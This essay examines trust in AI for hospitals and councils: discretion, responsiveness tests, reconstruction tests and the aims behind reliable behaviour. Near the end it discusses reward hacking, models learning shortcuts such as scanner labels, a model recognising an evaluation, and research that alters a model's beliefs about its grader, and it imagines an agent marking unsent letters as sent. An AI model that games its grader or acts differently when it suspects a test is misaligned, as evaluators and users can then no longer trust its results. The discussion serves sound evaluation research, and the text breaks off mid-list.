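Walker's definition of trust between people, quoted in *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022), adds that we expect those we trust to act in the awareness that others may hold them responsible. No scan reader has this awareness. It can be unreflective, so a stranger who leaves us room on the pavement may have it without thinking about us. Durán and Pozzi set out a related argument that normative expectations of an AI system are misplaced because the system is unaware that anyone trusts it.

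That argument confuses what an expectation is about with who has to meet it. Parents think a playground swing ought to bear a child's weight, even though the swing is not aware of anything. They would be confused only if they blamed the swing instead of the council when it broke.

### Default trust

Walker calls the unspoken expectation that other people and our surroundings will behave as they should "default trust". *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020) gives the example of passengers on a city's underground railway. Without vetting one another, each expects the others to leave enough room on the platform and knows that the others expect the same. A place or activity in which people share such expectations is a zone of default trust. *Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes Walker's description of being in one, where "one knows what is normal and what is out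 of place".

Default trust is "diffuse" when people place it in an organisation. Kearns describes a passenger who loses his seat at the gate because the airline sold it twice. He feels betrayed by the airline without having any particular ticket agent or programmer in mind. On Walker's view, he was relying on a way of organising people that is supposed to enable whoever fills each role to perform it well.

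Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani extend these ideas to artificial agents, such as programs that carry out financial transactions online. In their model, for A to trust B to do something requires that A has a normative expectation that B will do it, that B is responsible for doing it, and that A is disposed to expect B to do it responsibly. It must also be possible for A's expectation to be mistaken, and A must then develop a disposition to trust B.

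We can't simply call a program responsible, so the requirement of responsibility is an obstacle to trusting one. Kearns explains that Buechner and Tavani therefore treat artificial agents as part of the environment that people trust. On the underground, for example, passengers deal with a "generic individual", meaning whoever happens to be there. Buechner and Tavani allow a computer network to be the generic individual, whereas Walker had only people in mind.

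*A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* considers the objection that we can only predict what artificial agents will do, as we predict that dough will rise in the oven, and that it would make no sense to resent dough for failing to rise. The paper replies that in a zone of default trust, people can have normative expectations of both strangers and artificial agents. This reply needs support, because it assumes that such expectations make sense for artificial agents, which the objector doubts.

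Networks of programs can belong to a zone of default trust as long as a person or organization answers for them. If a bank's payment program sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the customer can complain to the bank, because it undertook to handle payments properly. The customer can't complain to the program itself, just as someone who buys a flat loaf can complain to the baker but not to the dough.

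### Giving a system discretion

Default trust is too general a notion for deciding how much a hospital should leave to a particular program. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) connects trust with discretionary authority, which is more definite. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Nickel explains discretion as the authority to answer a question that principles set out in advance do not settle. A clinician trusts an AI system if she is disposed to give it this authority over a question of practical importance because she predicts that it will perform well and holds that it ought to.

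Both parts of this definition are necessary. A clinician who lets a program decide only because she has no better option doesn't trust it. A clinician who thinks a program works as it should but gives it no authority, perhaps because she has no use for it, doesn't trust it either.

The normative expectation comes from the program's purpose. If a hospital uses a program to help decide whether to discharge patients, the program ought to be reasonably good at predicting which of them will die or have to return. Many programs also present things as true, for instance by labelling part of a scan. Nickel thinks that norms like those for human assertion apply to such programs, so users are entitled to expect a program's statements to be justified and not deceptive.

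In Nickel's main example, a clinician used to combine the available data with her own observations to decide whether a frail patient should have a certain intervention. Now she relies largely on a program's colour-coded risk score. The program answers the question she used to answer, and becomes "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". The obligation concerns how the program answers, but the people who designed and deployed it have to fulfil it. This lets Nickel base a standard on a program's function, as Simion and Kelp do, without claiming that the program itself has obligations.

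Nickel contrasts this with the view that trusting a program just means monitoring it less. On that view, a clinician whose trust proves unwise has only herself to blame. Nickel thinks the program's makers may also be to blame, because they invited her to leave the question to the program.

Some of these invitations are deliberate appeals to emotion. Nickel quotes Siau and Wang's advice to industry that representing an AI system as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help users trust it. *Damages to Trust* (Walker, online edition 2012), a chapter of *Moral Repair*, begins with a swindler from the film *House of Games* who wins strangers' trust by pretending to trust them. Trust based on a friendly interface is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, even if the interface isn't a swindle. Inviting trust may give the makers an obligation, but it doesn't show that they will fulfil it.

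### When the system settles a diagnosis

Some programs already make the final decision on certain scans. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal. It sends the possibly abnormal ones to radiologists and writes the whole report for the normal ones, which no radiologist then needs to see. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it sent on 99.8 per cent of the abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) but recognised only 36.4 per cent of the normal ones as normal (its specificity).

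Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal. The program would wrongly clear 6 of those and correctly clear 2,548 of the 7,000 normal ones. It would have the final say on 2,554 X-rays, about a quarter of them all, and would be wrong on about one in 426 of those. Its discretion is one-sided, since it can close a case but can't diagnose a disease.

Suppose one of the 6 belongs to a woman with an early lung tumour. Her doctor lets the program decide whether the X-ray is normal and tells her it is, and the tumour grows for another year. We can't tell who failed whom without knowing how the error happened.

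The X-ray may have come from a portable machine. If the maker said the program worked on portable machines without testing it on any, the maker failed both the doctor, who relied on that claim, and the patient. If the maker had warned against using portable machines and the hospital ignored the warning, the hospital failed them. Or perhaps the woman had been coughing up blood, and the doctor took a normal X-ray to mean nothing was wrong. In that case the doctor failed her, because the program was authorized only to judge whether the X-ray looked normal, not whether she was ill.

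Everyone may also have taken proper care, and the tumour may have been one of the few that the program was bound to miss. The report ought to have been correct, but perhaps nobody wronged her. The hospital still owes her an explanation and prompt treatment. There is also a case for compensation, because other patients benefited from faster reports while the error harmed her.

Nickel holds that the makers owe their obligation to the doctor, who transferred her authority in an act of trust. But the patient has more to lose, and Nickel also mentions a duty of due care towards patients. Nickel's account has more difficulty with cases where managers install the program and give the doctor no choice. By Nickel's definition, she then doesn't trust the program, but its makers surely owe her and her patients just as much as if she had chosen it. The obligation therefore seems to arise because the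 program settles questions the doctor would otherwise settle, whether or not anyone trusts it. This makes the notion easier to use, because an evaluator can find out which questions a program settles without studying the doctor's attitudes.

### A lift, a guide dog and a hospital department

People have normative expectations of most products, so these expectations alone are too common to mark out anything like trust. A lift, for example, ought to stop level with the floor, and its owner and the maintenance company have to make sure that it does. But passengers give it almost no discretion, because they choose the floor and rules that engineers wrote beforehand determine the rest. A scan reader does have discretion, even though the numbers inside it already determine its answer to any scan, because nobody can turn those numbers into a rule the hospital could use to predict the answer.

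Al notes that defenders of trust in AI point to animals and institutions as other non-human parties we can trust. A guide dog has more discretion than a lift. Its handler chooses where to go, but trainers teach the dog to disobey a command to step into the path of a car. If the training school passes a dog that isn't ready and it leads its handler into traffic, the school has failed the handler. If a well-trained dog bolts once at a firework, perhaps nobody has failed the handler. Nickel's account doesn't depend on whether the dog is fond of its handler. The example shows that people can sensibly give discretion to something that can't bear an obligation.

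Normative expectations can apply to a hospital department. If a scan result goes missing between two shifts, the patient can complain to the radiology department even if every member of staff followed the procedure. The department can admit that the procedure was bad, change it and pay compensation. Purves and colleagues model trust in AI on trust in institutions, but in this respect an AI system that reads scans is more like a dog, because someone else has to respond to complaints about it.

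### Whether this is only trust in the makers

If only people can bear the obligation, then perhaps only people are trusted. Nickel attributes this view to Sutrop's *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, according to which trust in AI is nothing more than trust in the people who design, deploy and oversee it. One objection is that a radiologist has usually never met these people and couldn't name them. They don't know her either, so they can't respond to her particular needs, which some theories say trust requires.

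Nickel answers the reply with the example of someone in quarantine who orders goods online and comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without ever seeing a courier or knowing whether there is more than one. This seems to be trust in people, so trust doesn't require acquaintance.

Another difficulty for Sutrop's view is that the radiologist follows the program's answers, not the designers' opinions, and good designers can produce a bad program. Nickel suggests that the radiologist trusts the designers through the program, much as a concertgoer may judge a composer through the music without knowing the composer's name. Nickel leaves open whether trust in AI is ultimately trust in people. Another paper with the same title as Nickel's, *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, calls Nickel's approach reductive, while Durán and Pozzi list it separately from Sutrop's.

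The hospital doesn't have to settle this classification. It needs evidence from tests of the program, even if it thinks well of the makers, because sincere and careful people may have made a poor program. It also needs to know about the makers, because the program can't answer a complaint. Sutrop is right that complaints should go to them.

The parcel example also makes the problem of unknown makers look easier than it is. If a parcel disappears, the customer can complain to the delivery company. But if a hospital uses a freely available model that a contractor modified for it, the original developer may disclaim responsibility for the modified version, and the contractor may have closed. "Whoever made this" then refers to nobody who can respond. Two scan-reading systems with identical code could therefore differ in whether anyone can respond to a complaint about them.

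### What to ask about a system's discretion

Nickel proposes four questions for deciding whether a clinician's trust in a system is well placed:

1. Over what question does she give the system authority?
2. Are there good reasons for doing so?
3. Does she have access to those reasons?
4. Is the authority properly limited?

The reasons for giving a program authority can be practical as well as epistemic. A program may make fewer mistakes than the clinician, but it may also cost less or make decisions more consistent across a ward. An evaluator should distinguish these reasons, since a hospital could save money by giving authority to a program that is worse for patients.

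The clinician, not the system, needs the reasons. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* describes someone who applies a rule of logic correctly without understanding why it is valid. An observer who understands the rule and has seen this person apply it without mistakes can reasonably accept the conclusions. A radiologist is in a weaker position because she has no rule to check and must depend on tests. Nickel adds that an explanation of a single answer differs from a reason to give a program authority. The clinician may get that reason from her training or from helping to design the program, before she has seen any of its answers.

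Clinicians may also lack information about what else a program does. Nickel gives the example of managers who use a clinical program to compare staff performance. If the staff don't know about this and wouldn't agree to it, their trust is unsound, however accurate the program is.

The limits on a system's authority should depend on the circumstances. Kearns used to lend his car to a friend with a new American licence, until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still lets the friend drive alone near home, but goes along in the city. A hospital could likewise let a program clear X-rays from machines on which it has a good record, and have a radiologist read the rest. Nickel warns that a program can gain authority beyond its limits when people defer to it against their better judgement, or lose skills they no longer practise. A right to overrule the program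 may be of little use if colleagues treat its answer as the reasonable one.

Readers A and B are equally accurate overall, but A warrants more discretion because it flags most of its errors. The collapse objection applies to this difference, because it is a difference in reliability on part of the task. The objection doesn't apply to how much authority a hospital actually gives a reader. Two hospitals could use the same code, one to suggest a second look and the other to close cases, and a missed tumour would be far more dangerous in the second.

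Nickel's four questions do not cover who is accountable for the system's mistakes, although the account depends on someone being accountable. An evaluator should add this as a fifth question and ask for names, contracts and a complaints procedure.

### Agents with long tasks

Delegating a long task is more complicated than delegating a single question. AI agents now work for hours or days without help. Suppose a hospital asks one to clear its backlog of follow-up scans over a weekend. The agent reads thousands of old reports, books appointments, writes to patients, and closes the records of those who need nothing more.

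Nobody could list beforehand all the questions the agent will have to settle, such as whether "repeat if symptoms persist" calls for an appointment, or whether it may cancel a routine scan to make room for an urgent one. If it makes 200 independent judgements and gets each right 99.5 per cent of the time, it has about a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes. Some mistakes matter much more than others, though. A patient can ignore a duplicate letter, but if the agent wrongly closes a patient's record, that patient may never hear from the hospital again.

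Limiting what the agent may do is therefore more practical than listing what it may decide. The hospital could let the agent book appointments but require a person to approve each closure. An evaluator would then have to check how closures are approved in practice. If an employee approves 600 of them with one click, the agent still has the discretion that the rule was meant to withhold.

A human clerk would also have a sense of what is normal, so no manager has to tell a clerk not to shorten the backlog by marking unsent letters as sent. Default trust covers this kind of expectation, but the hospital can't assume that a new agent will meet it. An evaluator could test this by giving the agent the same task in a copy of the hospital's system, where marking unsent letters as sent is the quickest way to finish.

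If the agent closes the wrong record, the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the hospital may blame one another. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt, like Ryan, reject the excuse that AI is beyond its makers' control. This rules out blaming the agent, but doesn't settle which people should answer for the mistake. The hospital needs to agree on that before the weekend. The developer might answer for its claims about the model, the company for the controls that keep the agent within its permissions, and the hospital for what it permitted. The hospital should let the agent pass work to other companies' agents only if the agreement covers them too.

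## Responsiveness to dependence and to moral facts

Responsiveness means changing what one does because of a relevant reason, and another person's dependence can be such a reason. For example, a clerk may be clearing a hospital's backlog of follow-up scans when a patient writes that she is waiting for her result before deciding on an operation. A good clerk would look for that result sooner, even if the rules for closing records didn't require it. Some philosophers think responsiveness is most of what makes people trustworthy. Unlike goodwill, it shows in behaviour, so an evaluator may be able to test a program for something like it.

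### Jones's definition of trustworthiness

In 2012, after giving up her goodwill theory, Karen Jones proposed a definition of trustworthiness. B is trustworthy towards A in some area if B is competent in that area and, if A counted on B there, would treat this as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* quotes and adapts Jones's definition.

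*From Trust to Trustworthiness* defends the same definition and explains its terms. You count on someone when you plan around an expectation about them and will be worse off if it turns out false. A compelling reason is one that other reasons can outweigh, but not easily. A friend who promised to drive you to the airport is still trustworthy if she rushes to her father's hospital bed instead. B also has to recognize who is counting on her and for what, because she will let people down if she notices too little and become meddlesome if she sees dependence everywhere.

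Friendship or professional conscience can lead someone to treat another's dependence as a reason to act, but fear cannot. A frightened employee pays close attention to his boss's expectations to avoid punishment. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* tests this by removing the threat. If the employee stops caring what the boss needs when he knows that nobody will punish him this time, the boss's dependence was never his reason. Self-interest cannot make dependence a reason either. Hardin's example is Trifonov, a merchant in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who has an arrangement with an army officer to profit from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies the arrangement existed.

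In both cases, changing one circumstance shows what the person was responding to. An evaluator can test a program the same way without first deciding whether it has motives.

### Al's argument and language models

In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al builds on Jones's work to argue against applying the concept of trust to AI. Al explains that we need other people's help, which leaves us vulnerable to what they do. Trusting people reduces this vulnerability because it shows them that we are counting on them, which a trustworthy person takes as an extra reason to help. But a car is no less likely to break down because its driver expects it to keep going, and YouTube's recommendations do not improve when viewers trust them. Similarly, blame might make a friend more careful with secrets, but it has no effect on the routes Google Maps suggests. Al concludes that we should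 trust the people who develop and use AI systems, since they can respond to trust and blame.

Al accepts that animals and institutions can be trustworthy if they are responsive. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, but a parrot that talks on command does not. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect.

The dog is a difficult case for Al, however. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a dog can anticipate what others will do, but only humans can take into account that someone else's plans rest on assumptions about them. Dogs therefore seem to fail Jones's definition. They meet only a looser standard, which requires just that they behave differently when someone depends on them. Some programs might meet that standard too.

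Language models cast doubt on Al's premise that AI cannot respond to being trusted, though not on Al's account of what trust is for. Suppose a father asks a chatbot about doses of a painkiller, then adds that he is about to give some to his daughter and has no pharmacist to ask. A good model will ask how much she weighs and what she has already taken. Its answer changes because he has said that he depends on it, whereas a car does not respond to its driver's dependence. This is not a counterexample, because Al limits the argument to narrow AI, but that limit means the argument may not cover the systems people most often confide in.

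It is unclear how well language models respond to dependence. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), by Li and colleagues, added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to test questions and claimed large improvements. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found that the headline figure, a relative improvement of 115 per cent, came from choosing the most successful sentence for each comparison. The original results showed an improvement of 2.6 per cent when averaged over all the sentences, and a new experiment found a statistically insignificant improvement of 1 per cent.

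Those models are now old, and test scores are in any case the wrong measure of responsiveness. A model that already does its best can't do better when someone pleads with it. A radiologist who read scans more accurately for patients who begged would be failing the others. Dependence should affect how a model handles risk, for example what it checks, when it gives a warning and when it declines to guess.

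*ContextAdapt* (2026) comes closer to testing this, by varying the stakes in professional scenarios. Across 12 models, responses were appropriate in 93.7 per cent of high-stakes cases and 83.4 per cent of low-stakes ones. The two rates differed by more than 20 percentage points in 43 of 144 combinations of model, professional field and value, such as confidentiality. In 5 of those 43, the model did worse when the stakes were high. In one set of scenarios, the share of appropriate responses from Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 per cent at low stakes to 30 per cent at high stakes.

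Models also respond to changes that have no consequences for anyone. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing only the units of the payoffs in games moved one model's rate of cooperation by as much as 64 percentage points. The five models' rates often moved in opposite directions. In experiments with people, even large changes in real money usually have modest effects.

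Cautious wording is not good evidence of responsiveness either, because a model can sound cautious when very little is at stake. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity that makes a model more cautious when added to its processing and less cautious when subtracted. With the pattern added, the model told someone buying a laptop to consider their long-term financial goals.

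Al's premise is too strong for language models, because what users say about their dependence can change what these models do. But a model may be reacting to words that usually accompany high stakes rather than to the stakes themselves. An evaluator can tell which by describing the same dependence in both plain and emotional language, and by using the emotional language when nothing depends on the answer.

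### Institutions and the facts that should decide

Dependence is not always the right thing to respond to. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* gives the example of a spy when a liberation army and its genocidal enemy are both counting on the spy to do opposite things. An official who decides who gets rent support has a milder version of this problem. The applicant is counting on being approved, other applicants are counting on there being money left, and taxpayers are counting on the official to refuse people who do not qualify. The official should respond to the facts that settle who qualifies.

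Purves and colleagues treat an AI system as part of the institution that uses it. They hold that a trustworthy system is competent at its task, is responsive to the morally salient facts governing the decision (those that morally ought to bear on it), and publicly provides evidence of both. Their account draws on Walker's idea of default trust and on earlier work by Purves and Davis about police and courts.

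That earlier work, *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, adapts Jones's definition to institutions, which may be unable to treat anything as a reason. The adapted definition instead requires an institution to respond to people's dependence by design. Its procedures and incentives must be intended to make staff act as people are counting on them to, and must succeed to a satisfactory degree. In the Rampart scandal, which implicated as many as 70 Los Angeles police officers in crimes such as stealing cocaine from evidence lockers, an internal inquiry blamed inadequate supervision. The paper argues that the weak supervision made the department less trustworthy even before anyone took advantage of it. It offers the term "quasi-trustworthiness" for readers who think only people can be trustworthy.

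This is close to what an evaluator of AI needs, because it replaces a motive with a structure that people can inspect. It also explains the demand for public evidence. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. COMPAS had rated his risk as high, but its method was a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out whether it had weighed all the right facts. He appealed, arguing in part that he had a right to an accurate and individualised decision, and lost.

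Purves and colleagues apply their account only to systems that inform decisions about "qualification problems", in which someone must decide whether a person qualifies for a beneficial or harmful treatment, such as a loan, benefits, parole or a prison sentence. Their 2024 extended abstract derives this limit from "reasonable assumptions" about trust but doesn't state them. One clear purpose of the limit is to exclude mere tools, which helps the account escape the dilemma Purves and colleagues pose for other accounts. A program that forecasts rain can be competent, but no moral facts govern whether it should forecast rain, so it can be responsive only to facts about the weather.

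The limit would work better if it applied to decisions rather than whole systems. Scan readers A and B report a medical fact, whether a tumour is present. The agent clearing the hospital's backlog mostly books appointments and writes letters, but it also decides whose routine scan to cancel to make room for an urgent one, which is a qualification problem.

### Changing one fact at a time

To test whether a program responds to the right facts, an evaluator can change one relevant fact in an application, then one irrelevant fact, and see whether each change alters the decision.

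Suppose a council gives rent support to any household with less than £600 a month left after paying its rent. A cleaner earns £1,500 a month and pays £850 in rent, which leaves £650, so she does not qualify. If her rent were £950, she would have £550 left and would qualify. If she lived in a different postcode with her actual income and rent, she still would not qualify.

The council is considering two programs, C and D, that each decided 95 per cent of last year's applications correctly. It takes 200 applications that both programs rightly refused and makes two altered copies of each. One copy has a rent high enough for the household to qualify, and the other has a new postcode. The council also runs the original applications again, because some programs give different decisions on the same application.

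| | Program C | Program D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on last year's applications | 95% | 95% |
| Refusal becomes approval when the rent changes | 188 of 200 (94%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Refusal becomes approval when the postcode changes | 6 of 200 (3%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Refusal becomes approval when nothing changes | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

D has learned to use postcodes as a substitute for rents, which worked well last year because the two went together. A simple measure of responsiveness is the rate of change after the relevant alteration minus the rate after the irrelevant one:

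R = P(decision changes | relevant fact changes) − P(decision changes | irrelevant fact changes)

R is 0.91 for C and 0.10 for D. A program that refused everyone would score 0. So would one that tossed a coin for each application, because its decisions would change equally often in both conditions. The council should still look at the separate rates, because it would have a serious problem, even with a high R, if changing an applicant's apparent ethnicity altered 3 per cent of decisions and rerunning the same applications altered none.

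Some facts can't be changed without changing others. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a language model to write pairs of loan applications, making the smallest edits needed for a feature to be clearly present in one and clearly absent in the other. This works for many features, but changing an applicant's age from 60 to 25 also requires changing a record of 30 years with the same employer. Irrelevant material can also come from outside the application. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places an unrelated text or picture before a moral question, and a council could likewise place one before an application.

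A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. The council's rule settles this for rent, but a lender might find that people who left school early miss more repayments. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* discusses Deborah Hellman's argument that using such a fact can compound an injustice, if people left school early because the schools available to them were bad. One evaluator would then count schooling as relevant because it predicts repayment, while another would say it ought to make no difference. The test can show that a program's decisions depend on schooling, but not whether they should.

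The paper also argues that people cannot detect this kind of unfairness from a program's results, and need access to its inner workings. Statistics on how many people in each group get loans do not reveal it. Changing one fact at a time in an application reveals more, and a company can let an auditor run these altered applications without disclosing its code. Examining the code would not show whether an applicant's schooling reflects an earlier injustice either, because that depends on facts about the schools.

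### Lumbroso's reconstruction test

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice an AI agent makes should come with this information, in a form other people can test. Without it, they may be unable to tell a real decision from a rubber stamp, which Lumbroso defines as an approval that would have been given regardless of the content.

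Lumbroso's example of oversight without reasons comes from Virginia, where a program identifies low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. Judges could follow or ignore its recommendation without explaining why, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than white defendants. Altering the program's inputs would not have revealed this, because the difference came from how judges used the score. This finding supports Purves and colleagues' decision to assess the institution as well as the software. The council should likewise send some altered applications through its caseworkers.

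In the format Lumbroso recommends, an agent records the options, its recommendation, the reasons for it, its confidence, and a "falsifier", meaning whatever would lead it to revise the recommendation. The reconstruction test then has two parts:

1. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the record. The evaluator describes a change in the circumstances, and the reader predicts whether the agent's choice would change, pointing to what in the record supports the prediction.
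2. The evaluator gives the original task to the same version of the same model, once as it was and once with the change. The model does not see the record. The evaluator compares its choices with the reader's prediction.

In Lumbroso's worked example, an agent recommends a way of keeping users logged in to a mobile app. According to the record, the agent would recommend a different method if a security review required the app to be able to cut off a user at their next request. A reader should therefore predict that the agent will change its recommendation if the review requires this, but not if only the app's colour scheme changes.

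The second part matters because a model can write reasons that did not influence its choice. *MoReBench* (2025) grades written moral reasoning partly on whether it identifies the key considerations and avoids highlighting irrelevant ones. Program D might meet that standard if it attached a paragraph about rent to every refusal. But it would do badly on Lumbroso's test, because a reader would predict that a higher rent would reverse the refusal, and more than half the time it would not.

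A prediction may fail because the agent had a reason it did not record, because the second run lacked some context, or because the model is unstable. Lumbroso therefore treats failures as grounds for investigation. Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case. An audit of records from Lumbroso's own practice suggests one obstacle, since all ten falsifiers it examined described the consequences of a mistake rather than what would change the decision.

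Passing the test does not show that an agent responds to the right facts. If D accurately recorded "refused because of postcode; would approve in the north of the city", a reader could predict its choices very well, but the decision would still be wrong. The applicant would at least know what to appeal against, so the test is most useful alongside a judgement about which facts should count.

### Whether responsiveness is only finer reliability

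The collapse objection applies to programs C and D much as it did to the scan readers. If rents rise in one postcode next year, D will start refusing people who qualify. A critic can say that the altered applications matter only because they helped predict this.

The critic seems largely right about responsiveness to dependence. The father wants a safe dose for his daughter, and an evaluator can describe and score that task, including whether the model asks for a child's weight before recommending a dose. The father would lose nothing if the model took no account of his situation but gave equally safe advice to everyone. Al could reply that the father would then be relying on the model and not trusting it, but that would not give the father a reason to want a different model.

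The critic's case is weaker for moral facts. Suppose rents and postcodes always go together as they did last year, so D is never less accurate than C. D refuses the cleaner because of her postcode. The refusal is correct, since she has £650 left after rent, but she can object that a decision supposed to be about her rent ignored it. A student whose teacher marked her essay by its handwriting has the same complaint, even if she got the mark she deserved. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* similarly argues that discrimination depends on whether a process gave people's interests equal consideration, as well as on its results. Someone who thinks only results matter will not be persuaded, but most people would not accept a loan decision based on their surname even if surnames predicted repayment.

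Patients have no such complaint about scan readers. If B detected something that accompanied tumours in every patient and on every scanner, now and in future, nobody could reasonably object that it had looked at the wrong thing. The hospital owes patients a correct reading, but the council owes applicants proper grounds as well as a correct decision. In decisions about who qualifies for something, the grounds matter to the people affected even when they don't change the result. This is a better reason for Purves and colleagues' limit than any general assumption about trust.

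## The aims behind reliable behaviour

Suppose that scan reader B has learned to rely on a label in the corner of each image, which names the scanner, instead of on signs of disease. The hospital has one scanner in its cancer ward and another in its screening clinic. Each produced 500 of the 1,000 test scans, and tumours appear in 475 of the ward's scans and 25 of the clinic's. B reports a tumour whenever the label names the ward's scanner, so it is right on 950 scans, misses 25 tumours and gives 25 false alarms. Reader A has the same number of correct answers, misses and false alarms, but it responds to the tumours.

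If the hospital swaps the two scanners, A will do as well as before, but B will be right on 50 scans in 1,000 and will miss 475 tumours. The hospital could not predict this from good calibration on the test scans.

Real systems have made similar mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia program from 2018 that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, and a video game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

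A system's aim here means whatever its behaviour keeps following when things that usually occur together no longer do. To find out what B follows, the hospital can cover the label or replace it with the other scanner's. Only B's answers will change. This is the same kind of test as changing an applicant's postcode, and it is easy to run once somebody suspects the label, but harder if the system may notice that it is being tested.

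### Intentions that designers build in

In *Intentional machines* (2022), Georg Starke and colleagues reply to Hatherley's claim that AI systems have no motivation. They propose assessing a medical AI system on three dimensions, each with its own question:

- **Reliability:** will the system break down?
- **Competence:** how well does it perform its task when it is working?
- **Intentions:** why does it act as it does?

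The questions about reliability, competence and intentions adapt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical make-up, by its design and by its purposes. A program that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy would be competent but unreliable if it gave the most accurate diagnoses available but kept crashing during the procedure. A success rate measured in real use would cover both competence and reliability, so what the questions mainly add is intentions.

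Starke and colleagues think that designed objects, including programs, can carry people's intentions, although programs do not form intentions by themselves. They take an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Some Berlin apartment houses used to have a key that stuck in the front door after unlocking it. To get the key back, a tenant had to push it through the keyhole and lock the door from the other side. The key made tenants lock the door, as the landlord wanted, even when the landlord was away. Similarly, a program might recommend a company's drug because the program's developer has financial ties to that company. Such a conflict of interest would count against the intentions the program carries, as would secrecy about its development or systematic bias against some patients.

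The hospital can investigate such things, for instance by asking who paid for each reader's development, but the answers might not distinguish A from B. B's makers may have wanted it to find tumours as sincerely as A's makers did. Nobody wanted B to read labels, but training favoured label-reading because it raised B's score. The landlord could see from the key's shape what it would make tenants do, whereas the makers of a trained program may not know what it has learned. Similarly, a program can be biased against a group of patients without anyone intending it.

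Starke and colleagues also suggest that intentions may come last in an assessment of medical AI, although people often judge one another's intentions first. We usually assume that a healthy adult has some basic competence, but a hospital would not consider a program without measurements of its performance. Assessing intentions last suits the two readers, which have both passed the accuracy test. Aims matter no less for being assessed last, because a high score can result from a bad aim.

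### Competence and alignment

A developer's intentions and a system's behaviour are separate matters for Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They consider assistants that carry out long sequences of actions for a user, such as organising a birthday party and paying for the venue. On their account, trust in an assistant is justified if the assistant meets two conditions:

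- **Competence:** it has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do.
- **Alignment:** it is aligned with the user's values and interests.

Its developers must also be competent enough to build such an assistant, and have the motives and commitments to align it with users' interests and not only their own.

Alignment can fail by accident or by design. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developer trained it on a forum where people without medical expertise discuss illnesses. It gives convincing but unsafe advice, which the developer did not intend. They also imagine a holiday assistant whose developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay, while the user thinks it follows the user's own preferences. Starke and colleagues' dimension of intentions covers the holiday assistant well. B is more like the medical assistant, which that dimension may not cover.

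The medical assistant might be incompetent, though. One way to tell incompetence from a wrong aim is to check whether a system that fails at its task succeeds at something else. B is still excellent at reading labels after the scanners move, and the holiday assistant is good at sending customers to companies that pay. If the medical assistant's bad advice follows no pattern, it may just know too little medicine. If the advice consistently matches whatever was popular on the forum, the assistant is competent but has learned the wrong aim.

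Manzini and colleagues recommend collecting evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices, and governance by third parties such as regulators. At the design level, developers should test the assistant, study how people interact with it and keep monitoring it after release. At the organisational level, they should demonstrate that they are trustworthy themselves, and a published description of how a model should behave would be one piece of evidence at this level.

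Design tests alone are not enough, partly because developers cannot foresee every situation. Two assistants might compete to book tickets for the same concert, or represent friends who want to eat at different restaurants. Outside governance also helps because a company that takes payments from hotels may not want to publicise them. Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, accept that all this evidence can signal trustworthiness but cannot prove it.

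For A and B, the hospital could ask for tests with altered labels, ask whether each maker routinely looks for such shortcuts, and let an outside auditor choose some of the tests. This is better than examining the makers' intentions alone. But "alignment" is a name for the result users want, not a way to recognise it. An assistant might behave well in tests because it follows users' interests, or because it follows something else that leads to the same behaviour in those tests.

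### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A version of this problem arises when language models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what people want, the model's behaviour doesn't show which of these it has learned. Højmark and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They measure it by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

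To do this, they had to change those beliefs, much as the hospital might change the label on a scan. Stating the grader's preferences in the instructions would not have worked well, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 took the contrast between grader and users for a test and sided with the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore used further training:

1. They took two copies of the same version of a model.
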